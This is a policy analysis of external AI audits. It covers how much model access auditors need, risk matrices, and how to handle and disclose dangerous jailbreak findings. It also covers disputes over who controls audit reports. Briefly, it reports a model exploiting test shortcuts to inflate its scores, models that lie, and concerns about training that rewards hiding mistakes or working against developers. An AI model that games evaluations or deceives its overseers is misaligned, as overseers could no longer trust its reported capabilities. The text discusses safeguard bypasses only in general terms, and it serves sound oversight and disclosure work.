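Deeper access makes controls harder to design, so developers and auditors need to know when that access is worth the extra work. Goyal and colleagues studied this by jointly varying how far into a model an auditor could see, how much data the auditor could collect, and how much computing power was available. Instead of using human auditors, they trained "probes", small neural networks that examine a model's responses, and sometimes its internal activity, to answer one audit question. They ran each combination 64 times.

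| Task | Models they examined | Data available | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small models built for the study | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Data and computing power |
| Detect a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another | 1,500 small models built for the study | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | Access to internals |
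| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access to one internal layer |

In the fairness task, deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more data reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because fairness, as the study defined it, depends on the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

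For the other tasks, a score of 0.5 means the probe did no better than chance, and 1 means it separated the two kinds of response perfectly. In lie detection, access to the internal layer closest to the output raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the internals scored 0.90. With access to that one layer, they scored 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000.

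A research interface could therefore show auditors one layer and hide the rest. It might not need to show the full layer. For each reply, Goyal and colleagues averaged the layer's activity and compressed it to 256 numbers, which should make the weights harder to work out.

The results on dishonest developers are less reassuring for remote testing. An auditor working through an interface has to trust that the responses come from the right model and the right question. When the probes had access to only the model's final answer, they did no better than chance, regardless of the amount of data and computing power. Their average score rose to about 0.69 when they had access to every internal layer. A developer could also fake the internal activity, but that would be harder than changing an answer.

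Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company that won't reveal a model's internals could bargain with auditors by offering more data or computing power instead. This would be reasonable for a fairness audit, but not for an audit of a company suspected of cheating. *Expanding External Access* is more sceptical about such trades in general, noting that some hidden flaws are very hard to find from the outside, even with all the training data.

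None of the study's three tasks involved searching for a misuse pathway, so its results can't establish how much access a test for biological or hacking misuse needs. The study also didn't test access to the weights themselves. The probes were trained on examples with known answers, which real auditors often lack. When the lie detectors were tested on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and access. Deeper access will probably help an auditor less with an unfamiliar problem than the best scores suggest.

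### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues compare the risks of different kinds of access in what they call an Access–Risk Matrix, which they published through RUSI in May 2026. Their summary counts six kinds of access, but the matrix itself divides them into eight rows. It covers seven risks:

- model theft, meaning that someone obtains a working copy
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model
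- model manipulation, such as adding a hidden flaw
- jailbreaks and other ways past the safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- credential compromise, such as a stolen password
- access persistence, when an account still works after the audit ends

The matrix also has a column for weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, which can result from the other risks. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. A medium rating means the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and a low rating means it contributes only a little. The table gives the ratings for four of the risks, with a dash where the matrix has no rating.

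| Kind of access | Model theft | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Settings and standing instructions | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | Low | High | – |
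| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | High | – |
| Connected tools and networks | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Model theft by someone who can read the internals is rated high because that person could copy the weights exactly. The technical controls are well suited to this danger. Hurel and colleagues recommend keeping the weights in a secure enclave, having the auditor work in an environment that doesn't allow exports, logging the sessions, and screening the auditor's staff. They also recommend a contract that protects the developer's property and requires the auditor to destroy data. A thief who passed the screening would still have to defeat the enclave.

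The risk of a jailbreak is also high when someone can only ask the model questions, because people find jailbreaks by asking questions. The technical controls for this risk are isolating any retraining and restricting access to part of the system used in safety training. Neither prevents an auditor from asking questions and reading the answers, which the developer invited the auditor to do. The remaining controls are a time limit on the testing and two measures that depend on the auditor's cooperation: a procedure for disclosing weaknesses and an agreement to disclose them responsibly.

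Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts are much simpler to remedy. Because they make the other risks worse, Hurel and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically and hardware keys that confirm a user's identity. The thieves who used up METR's model credits did so with a single exposed key.

The ratings describe how much a kind of access contributes to an attack, not how many people the attack could hurt. Hurel and colleagues consider evaluation results among the least risky kinds of access overall. That is reasonable for a developer worried about losing its model, but a results file containing a working misuse pathway could be the most dangerous document in the audit.

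The matrix is based on three online workshops held in late 2025 and consultations with individual experts, which together involved 39 people. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and want to refine them with data from real evaluations. Until then, the matrix is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement of risk.

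The recommended controls include screening personnel, vetting outside organisations, and setting an evaluator's access according to their clearance or the scope of the evaluation. These recommendations don't support the idea that technical controls make vetting unnecessary.

### What chemical weapons inspectors may see

Weapons inspectors face a similar conflict between scrutiny and secrecy. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997, lets a member country request a "challenge inspection" of a site where it suspects another member of cheating. The site may be a chemical company with valuable trade secrets or a military base with legitimate ones, so the treaty allows "managed access". The host country may:

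- remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals that the treaty lists, or traces of them
- have inspectors choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site

If the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. For example, a company that covers a reactor to hide its design might let inspectors take a sample from the pipe leading out of it.

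The same duty would be useful in AI audits. Anthropic doesn't show METR the details of its models' architecture. If METR suspected that a new design made a model harder to monitor, Anthropic could keep the design secret but run a test METR had written and return the result. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo would be stronger if OpenAI had to answer Apollo's question by some other means whenever it withheld information. Random selection would help too, because a developer that doesn't know which logs an auditor will ask for can't tidy only those logs in advance.

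But the comparison is imperfect, because inspectors at a chemical plant have a fairly narrow question to answer, while AI auditors often don't know in advance what kind of problem they will find. The rules also have little history in real disputes, since no country requested a challenge inspection for more than 25 years after the treaty took effect. Inspectors have therefore practised managed access for them mainly in exercises.

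### What an auditor can remember

Managed access limits what people learn as well as what they can carry. An inspector who never sees a machine can't describe it to a competitor. Developers can hide a training method from auditors in the same way, because they know before the audit that it is secret. But they can't hide a hazardous finding in advance, because it doesn't exist until the auditor makes it.

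Findings are also far smaller than models. A model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, would fill a terabyte. If the developer let no more than a gigabyte leave its systems each day, a thief would need 1,000 days to take the model. A 300-word prompt that defeats the model's safeguards takes up about two kilobytes, so it would easily fit within the daily limit, and a checker might not recognise it as dangerous. Even if the checker stopped it, the auditor could memorise the prompt, or remember the general approach and reconstruct it at home.

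The controls therefore protect the three kinds of sensitive material very differently.

| Control | Developer's secrets | Classified information | Hazardous findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Protects the weights, if the results don't reveal too much | Unsuitable for secret test questions, which would travel to the developer's servers | Little protection, because the auditor reads the results elsewhere |
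| Mock model | Protects the weights and the training data | Unsuitable for secret test questions, for the same reason | Some protection, if the auditor gets only a score |
| Sealed room with logged sessions and checked exports | Protects the weights and other files | Works only if the government has approved the room and cleared the people | Protects written findings but not memories |
| Managed access | Protects anything the developer knows it should hide | Can hide secrets from visitors, but can't authorise anyone to see them | Little protection, because nobody can hide a finding in advance |

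Technical controls can't replace a clearance for classified information, however well they work, because the law requires anyone with access to have one. The practical solution is to bring the model into a classified environment, as the US nuclear weapons agency did when it tested Anthropic's models in a top secret one.

Technical controls can provide most of the protection for the developer's secrets. They are weakest against know-how, such as a general sense of which training methods succeed. *Expanding External Access* warns that evaluators who work for several companies could pass on such knowledge without meaning to. Casper and colleagues would rely on nondisclosure agreements for on-site auditors, as developers already do for employees. But they doubt that a developer could give auditors as strong a reason to follow the rules as it gives its own staff without the support of outside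 law.

An audit's organisers can limit how many people learn a hazardous finding. Software could put thousands of harmful questions to the model, grade the answers automatically and show the auditor only the score. This would work for routine checks of a known weakness, but somebody still has to read a sample of the answers to verify the grading. Automatic grading is also less useful for finding new weaknesses, because a skilled tester learns from the details of each failure. If the organisers hid those details from everyone, they would lose much of the benefit of hiring experts.

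Controls on the developer's premises have no effect when an auditor tests a public model from home, on a laptop the developer has never seen. By the time the developer hears about a weakness, the auditor already knows about it and has probably saved it in a file.

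## How should a dangerous finding be handled before it is fixed?

Suppose an audit group is hired to test a model that is already on sale, and one of its testers finds a way to get biological advice that the model is supposed to withhold. The developer doesn't know about the weakness yet, and any customer who learned the method could use it. Until the developer fixes it, the group has to tell the people who can help without letting the method spread further. There is no standard procedure for this, but the group can borrow practices from software security, biosecurity and AI testing.

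### Stop and record

At first, only the tester knows about the finding. After one clear answer, the tester should stop asking rather than see how much more the model will produce. That answer is enough to show that the safeguard failed, and every further answer adds dangerous text to the file. The tester should save one copy of the input and the answer, along with the time, the model version, the settings and the account used.

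The developer will also want to know how often the method works. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports include this frequency, as well as how to reproduce the flaw and which policies it violates. The tester can measure the frequency without collecting more advice by running a short script that repeats the input 50 times, checks whether the model refused each time, and keeps only the count.

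The likely mistakes are ordinary, such as pasting a screenshot into the team's chat or letting a laptop copy the file to a cloud backup overnight. Asking another company's chatbot to tidy up the notes would reveal the method to that company. Deleting everything in alarm is also a mistake, because the group would then have no evidence to show the developer.

Some evidence is illegal to keep. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that few give guidance on sexual images of children, even though holding or submitting them as evidence may be a crime. The law on biological advice is usually less strict, but an audit group should check it before testing begins.

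### Grade the hazard

The tester tells the head of the audit, who asks a biologist to read the answer. Three people now know at least part of the finding, though the biologist doesn't need to see the input. The biologist judges whether the advice is correct and specific, whether a web search would have turned it up, and what else a person would need to use it. With these judgments and the tester's count, the group can judge whether a leak would add to the risk.

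Biology has no agreed scale for recording that judgement, but hacking has a draft one. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic proposed a scale, developed with industry partners, that scores a way past a model's safeguards on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of target or attack does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to use?
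- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

The scores add up to one of five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is several times as serious as the one before. A method that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools gets a 0, whatever the other answers are. Assessors can raise the final level, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A method would have scored highly if it had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same behaviour scores 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The group should therefore date each grade and revisit it as other tools improve.

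An audit group would need to change the scale in one way before using it to decide how to store a finding. A method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets the lowest score on the last question. That makes sense for measuring the current danger, but it means a finding is rated less serious because the auditor guards it well. When deciding on storage, the group should grade the finding as if it had already leaked.

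*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) recommends that developers publish their own rules for grading severity, drawing on standards such as BioTIER, a set of biology questions sorted by hazard. It says developers now grade outside reports by unpublished rules, so one company may treat a weakness as critical while another considers it minor. It also notes that a developer has a reason to understate a weakness that embarrasses it. Auditors can have the opposite bias, since a severe finding makes their work look more valuable, so it helps if the biologist grading the finding had no part in discovering it.

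### Keep it apart from ordinary files

Hurel and colleagues base their security advice on principles such as collecting as little data as possible, ending access on a set date, and assuming a break-in will happen. The group could apply these principles to this finding by splitting the record according to how much harm each part could do.

| Part of the record | Where to keep it | Who can open it |
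|---|---|---|
| That a test found a serious problem, and when | Ordinary audit files, under a code name | The audit team |
| General description of the method | Encrypted folder outside the shared drive | The tester, the head of the audit and whoever checks the fix |
| Exact input | Encrypted device with no internet connection | The tester and the head of the audit |
| The model's answer | A second encrypted device | The biologist and the head of the audit |

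Keeping the input and the answer on separate devices means one theft exposes only one of them. Two people can open each device, so the group won't lose access if somebody falls ill. The group must check whether its IT administrator can read the encrypted folder, because that would give another person access without anybody having decided to. A group that works for several developers should also avoid keeping a master list of unfixed weaknesses, because a thief would want that list more than any single entry.

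### Tell the developer

The group should contact the developer the same day, through a named person and an encrypted channel that both sides agreed on before the audit. The first message needs to say only that there is a severe biology finding. The group then sends the input over the encrypted channel. It doesn't need to send the model's answer, since the developer can use the input to generate one.

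By evening perhaps a dozen people at the developer know about the finding, including security staff, the engineers who maintain the safeguard and a biologist. If someone files the details in a tracking system that every engineer can search, hundreds more could read them. The group can't control who sees a report, but it can ask the developer in advance who will.

People without a contract often have nobody to report a finding to. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address to report a way past many of the safeguards on its model, and included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. The company had directed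 people to that address, although an ordinary email inbox is a poor place for such evidence.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay selected researchers to find weaknesses in their biological and chemical safeguards. These researchers must sign nondisclosure agreements, and Anthropic's bars them from disclosing weaknesses, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. But Anthropic accepts reports of weaknesses in Fable 5's hacking safeguards from anyone, without an agreement, and lets them warn other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure over Fable 5's hacking abilities. Biological weaknesses may also justify more caution, because a published method could help someone attack many people. That risk is a good reason to keep the method secret, but not to forbid researchers from ever saying that a repaired safeguard once failed.

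### What software security does

Software security has a well-tested compromise between secrecy and openness, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and the two publish an account once customers can protect themselves. If a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator can contact them all. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988.

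The finder normally sets a deadline, most often 90 days, and publishes when it passes even if the vendor has done nothing. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, uses 90 days and usually allows another 30 for customers to install a fix. CERT/CC's default is 45 days. Without a deadline, a vendor could keep asking the finder to stay silent while its customers remained exposed.

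Publishing a flaw carries risk even in software. The Decoder, citing the security company VulnCheck, reports that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed exploit fell from 120 days to 80 in the first half of 2026. About 23% of the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited were attacked on or before the day of disclosure.

This system works badly for weaknesses in AI models. Ninety days is far too long for a weakness that the developer of a hosted model can fix in an afternoon, and may be far too short for one with no clear cause. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that flaws in machine-learning systems are often harder to identify precisely than software flaws but can be easy to exploit. Google has said that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let a developer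 block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. Each can be right about some weaknesses, so the finder of a weakness can't tell on the first day how much time to fix it is fair.

A dangerous finding in an open-weight model may never be fixed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, warns that weaknesses now also have to be considered in versions that other people have retrained, which the original developer doesn't control.

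The threat to publish is also much less useful in biology. When a researcher publishes a software flaw, customers can switch off the affected program. The public has no such defence against someone who has obtained dangerous biological advice, so publishing the method would put people at risk because the developer was slow to act. A deadline still makes sense, but if the developer misses it, the auditor should tell a government or announce that the safeguard fails, and keep the method secret.

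### Warn other developers

A method that gets dangerous answers from one company's model may also work on other companies' models. The audit group could test this, but testing might break those companies' terms of use and would produce further dangerous answers. It could instead ask its own contact to pass on a warning, or send other developers a general description and offer details to those who need them.

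The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. As of May 2026 the members were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can exchange information about:

- weaknesses, including ways past safeguards
- threats, such as who is trying to steal or tamper with models
- dangerous capabilities

Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security purposes, such as improving a filter or designing a test. Without this limit, a company might hesitate to share a finding that could help a competitor improve its products. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says members have shared collections of methods for getting past safeguards, but it gives no numbers and doesn't say how quickly warnings arrive. The Forum plans to try sharing with frontier developers that aren't members. Until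 it does, a warning sent through the Forum won't reach xAI or any Chinese company. The audit group isn't a member either, so it can't send a warning through the Forum itself.

Outside the Forum, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. A finder who wants to warn a dozen organisations may spend a day or more filling in forms, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They built FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns one set of answers into a standard report for everyone affected. Only six questions are required, and the finder chooses the recipients. One option is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University, its experts review the report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think disclosure is warranted. When FLARE-AI opened in July 2026, it was a demonstration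 that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

FLARE-AI makes it easy to send a report to many recipients, which works very well for most flaws but is risky for this biology finding. The group could use it to announce that it has the finding without including the input. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which avoids giving attackers a single target.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by one published standard and notify every affected developer and government agency at the same time. This would solve most of the audit group's problems at this stage. But the clearinghouse's staff would know the unfixed weaknesses of every major model, so they would need stricter vetting than almost any auditor.

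### Decide whether to tell a government

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing, which can happen at any time, from incident reporting, which usually follows an event defined by a law or agreement. A weakness found in testing may have harmed nobody, so a reporting law may not apply to it. The group that found it then has to decide for itself whether officials need to know.

UK AISI and its US counterpart probably don't need to know about a finding that the developer can fix within a few days. The case for telling them is much stronger if there is no quick fix, several companies are affected, or someone seems to be using the method already. They can test the weakness on other models and already have contacts at the developers. An auditor without a clearance can report a finding to them, but officials who compare it with classified information may be unable to tell the auditor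 what they concluded.

Officials could also overreact. In June 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 after a report of a hacking weakness that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe as narrow. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the industry had no consistent way to judge such weaknesses. Anthropic hopes a shared scale will let companies and officials discuss a risk in the same terms. The audit group should therefore give officials the finding along with its grade, the reasons for the grade and the biologist's doubts.

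### Test the fix

On Thursday the developer says it has fixed the problem. The original tester tries the exact input again. A colleague who hasn't seen that input gets a general description of the approach and looks for other ways to trigger the problem. This means one more person knows about the finding, but someone who knows only the approach is more likely to try new variants. Both should test every way of accessing the model, since the fix may cover the chat service but miss the version that businesses use.

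A few failed attempts are weak evidence of a fix if the method never worked reliably, so testers need a count from the first day of how often it worked. If it worked half the time, the chance of ten failures in a row without a fix is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If it worked only 5% of the time, that chance is about 60%, and the tester would need 59 failures in a row to bring it below 5%.

A developer can also fix a weakness by making the model refuse nearly everything about biology, which would hurt doctors and students. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) designed BioTIER to measure refusals of dangerous biology questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a companion set of 144 harmless questions, some close to risky topics. A tester could run the harmless questions before and after the fix to see whether the model has stopped answering them.

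Repairing one weakness may still leave many similar ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of broadly effective ways to bypass the safeguards of two of four frontier models. After the repair, the group can close this finding but shouldn't report that the safeguard is sound.

### Keep or destroy the evidence

The developer has good reason to keep the input, because it should test future models for the same weakness. The audit group's copy is mainly useful if someone later disputes its findings. But every copy can be stolen, and the model's answer remains dangerous even after the developer fixes the model.

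The group can usually destroy the answer and keep the biologist's assessment of it. For the input, it could keep a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can recover a long input from the code, but anyone with the original file can recalculate the code and show that it matches. If the group gives the developer the code on the first day, neither side can later swap in a different input.

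A hash won't help if the developer loses the file or refuses to produce it. For the most serious findings, a government agency or another trusted body could hold a sealed copy until an agreed date. Before destroying any evidence, the group should confirm that no legal duty or dispute requires it to keep that evidence. It then has to delete every copy, including those in backups, on phones and in the tester's chat history. Two people should sign a record of what they destroyed and when.

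### If the developer does nothing

A developer may not reply promptly, or may say the finding isn't serious. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper say developers listen to it but contest its grades, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. Fear of lawsuits could make a company even less responsive, because a written record of a known danger may help someone prove negligence later.

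The group should first go above its contact, to the executive responsible for safety or a board committee. It should send the biologist's grade and ask for a written decision. If the developer disputes the severity, an outside expert both sides trust could read the answer and settle the question.

If that fails, the contract mostly determines whom the auditor may tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements in developers' bounty programmes are so broad that they bar researchers indefinitely from telling governments or other developers. An auditor bound by similar terms would have to choose between breaking a contract and leaving the public exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend that agreements explicitly allow reports to governments and to other companies with the same weakness, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period.

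An audit contract could name the agency, the contact and the number of days to wait before telling officials. For a severe weakness in a hosted model, a week without a fix or temporary restriction seems long enough. Other developers could get a warning at the same time as officials. The public should hear only that a safeguard has failed, and even that could wait if the announcement would prompt attackers to look for the method.

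Telling officials about a finding may not get it fixed, since neither UK AISI nor its US counterpart can order a developer to change its model. But an agency is harder for a developer to ignore than an auditor is, and it can bring in other parts of the government that do have legal powers.

The contract is also the auditor's best protection, together with dated records showing that the auditor told the developer first and revealed no more than necessary. However, no contract can make a developer invite the auditor back. Independent researchers have less protection, because trying to get harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and a developer's promise not to take legal action against well-meaning security researchers may not cover attacks on a model's safeguards. Laws that protect people who report dangers may help in some cases.

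### Design tests that leave less behind

The group would have had less to protect if its tests had produced less dangerous evidence. Several test designs achieve this, but they make the results somewhat less accurate or the work somewhat harder for others to repeat.

A stand-in task replaces a dangerous subject with a harmless one that needs similar skills. For example, testers can ask a model to help with a laboratory technique on a harmless microbe and safely keep every transcript. The result may not carry over to a dangerous microbe, since the model may have been trained on much more text about the harmless one. A stand-in also reveals little about safeguards, which are not designed to block harmless requests. A developer could temporarily set its filter to block a harmless topic and invite testers to get past it, but this would not test the model's own refusals, because its training to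 refuse would not cover that topic.

Auditors can keep dangerous material from the public by confining it to the test questions and withholding them. The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, and its makers haven't published the full set. A model answers by selecting the correct statements from a list, so its replies contain no written procedure. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, twice the average for expert virologists answering questions in their own fields.

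Secrecy makes such a test more accurate in one respect, because models may have memorised public tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly written tasks for this reason, but warns that tests commonly contain wrong answers or ambiguous questions. Outsiders can't find those errors in questions they can't read, and anyone who wants to repeat the test must ask its makers for access. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that exact replication may be impossible when it would reveal sensitive information.

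Holding some questions in reserve, in case the others leak, makes the score less precise. With 322 questions, a score of 44% has a margin of error of about 5.4 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 322)). Using only half the questions widens the margin to about 7.7 points.

Two teams can also split the work so that neither ends up with both a working method and a dangerous answer. One tries to get past the safeguards using mild questions, while the other measures what the model knows when the safeguards are off. But the two results are hard to combine. If the first team succeeds on 30% of questions and the unprotected model answers 60% correctly, multiplying the figures gives an estimate that an attacker would get a correct answer 18% of the time, assuming the two are unrelated. The true figure could be as high as 30% if the safeguards fail mainly on easy questions, or close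 to zero if they fail mainly on questions the model gets wrong.

Expert graders can divide the work in the same way, each reading a few steps of a long answer. No grader learns the whole procedure, but nobody notices when step eight contradicts step two. Even without contradictions, if each of ten steps is 90% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%, so an answer can get good marks from its graders and still be useless.

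Reading the whole record can change a result substantially. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and not counting those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Graders who saw only fragments could easily have missed the shortcuts. A reasonable compromise is to give most graders fragments and let one carefully vetted expert read a sample of complete answers, preferably on the auditor's premises and without taking a copy home.

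## Who decides what an audit report may publish?

After the developer has dealt with a dangerous finding, the auditor still has to write a report for people who weren't involved in the audit. The developer usually reads the draft first and can often remove parts of it, so readers have to judge the company's safety from a text the company helped edit.

### Three reasons for the same gap

Suppose a draft audit report says that a safeguard failed in 12 of 40 attempts when the testers used a particular method, and the published version omits the method. The developer may have objected that describing it would reveal how the safeguard was built, which a competitor could copy. An official may have objected that the testers got the idea from a classified briefing. Or a biologist may have warned that any customer could repeat the method. All three objections could be valid, and readers can't tell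 from the omission which one led to it.

| Reason for removal | Who can best judge the claim | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The developer, though it has an interest in the answer | When competitors know it anyway |
| Classified content | The agency that classified it | When the agency declassifies it |
| Hazard to the public | A specialist with no stake in the audit | When nobody can use it any more, which may be never |

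The stated reason for removing a passage matters because a hazard label suggests that the testers found something serious, while a trade secret label reveals little about how dangerous the model is. A developer could mislead readers by calling an embarrassing passage a hazard, which makes the removal look responsible, or by calling a real hazard a trade secret, which makes the model look safer than it is.

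ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, makes openness the default. It advises evaluators to withhold dangerous datasets, many of their test questions, and any details of adversarial tests that would help an attacker. It doesn't list trade secrets among the things to withhold, and it leaves the decision to the evaluator. Contracts with developers tend to protect trade secrets and let the developer decide what is published.

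### The dispute of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

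Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get used to working together. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information as standard practice, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

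The account of what the companies wanted on 5 October depends on anonymous sources, but the companies replied on the record and conceded a good deal. Anthropic confirmed that new evaluators need its approval. OpenAI distinguished between approving a report and removing parts of it, but this distinction matters less than it seems to, because a company that decides what is confidential and can remove it has a lot of influence over a report even without formally approving it.

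Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal between businesses, but a firm that audits a developer's safety is supposed to inform people outside the contract. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so.

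Nothing outside the contracts settled who decides what an audit report may publish. The one-page White House accord called for independent evaluation but did not explain how to do it. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking that evaluators control their own findings, but developers do not have to accept it.

### What counts as confidential

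OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. Testers must get written approval before they publish, and OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The agreements' terms are confidential, so readers of an audit report know them only if OpenAI reveals them.

The definition of confidential information includes the outputs of any model or version that the public can't yet use, along with anything a tester creates or discovers by using one. If a tester finds that an unreleased model lies about its work, that finding is immediately confidential. It may stop being confidential once the model is released, because the definition depends on what is public on the proposed publication date. But testers often use a version without safeguards, which OpenAI may never release, so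 results from that version could stay confidential.

Another excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. It also exempts noncommercial research on the version of OpenAI's technology that anyone can use. These terms are sensible for commercial information but work badly for hazards. A researcher who discovered that a public model would help with a weapon could publish the method without approval, while a harmless detail of how OpenAI trains its models could stay secret for decades. OpenAI's bounty programme for biological weaknesses has stricter rules, but not every auditor works under them.

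If the contract doesn't protect the public, the auditor has to do so. Apollo Research (2023) described a policy of "differential publishing", in which it decides how widely to share each project's results, from a few of its own staff to the whole world. It is cautious in unclear cases because publishing is almost impossible to reverse. In its later norms, it also promises to share sensitive information with as few people as is practical. An auditor that follows these rules is unlikely to publish a working misuse pathway, but nobody outside the organisation enforces the rules.

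### What Apollo and OpenAI agreed

At the end of September, Apollo Research proposed that embedded evaluations should test specific claims and end in public reports. Its November agreement with OpenAI follows this approach. Apollo will publish one report on whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and another on evaluations, use inside the company and whether OpenAI would detect such behaviour. Each will include the questions Apollo couldn't answer.

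Mowshowitz quotes the publication terms from Apollo's announcement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

For example, Apollo might conclude that training had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, and OpenAI might ask it to remove the description of the reward. Apollo could still publish the conclusion and warn readers that they can't see the main evidence for it. That is far better than removing the description without telling readers. But as with OpenAI's promise about access, OpenAI could use confidentiality as an excuse to remove bad news, and the quoted terms don't name anyone to settle disputes over whether a passage is confidential.

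A separate rule covers what employees tell the auditors. Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend in October. Apollo can report the missing hours if it finds them in the logs. If the logs are incomplete, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. The rule has some merit, because engineers can misremember, and a company takes a bigger risk by signing a false statement than by having an employee say something wrong in conversation. But the request may let OpenAI guess who spoke to Apollo. After the dismissals in the autumn, an engineer might prefer not to mention the weekend. Apollo would then never request an attestation,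 so it couldn't report that OpenAI had refused one.

### METR's reports on OpenAI

METR has published several reports on OpenAI, under terms that varied a lot. In its 2025 review of OpenAI's tests on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review but made one material edit, removing a mention of differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version. The mention was in METR's discussion of how OpenAI had responded to its recommendation to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches the "High" danger threshold. OpenAI asked for the removal because it considers unpublished drafts confidential.

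The edit was small, but it concerned the only one of METR's six most urgent recommendations that METR didn't count as implemented. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but didn't share them. The differences between the drafts might have helped readers understand how OpenAI's thinking had changed, and nothing in METR's description suggests they would have helped anyone misuse the model. Readers know about the edit only because METR disclosed it in a footnote.

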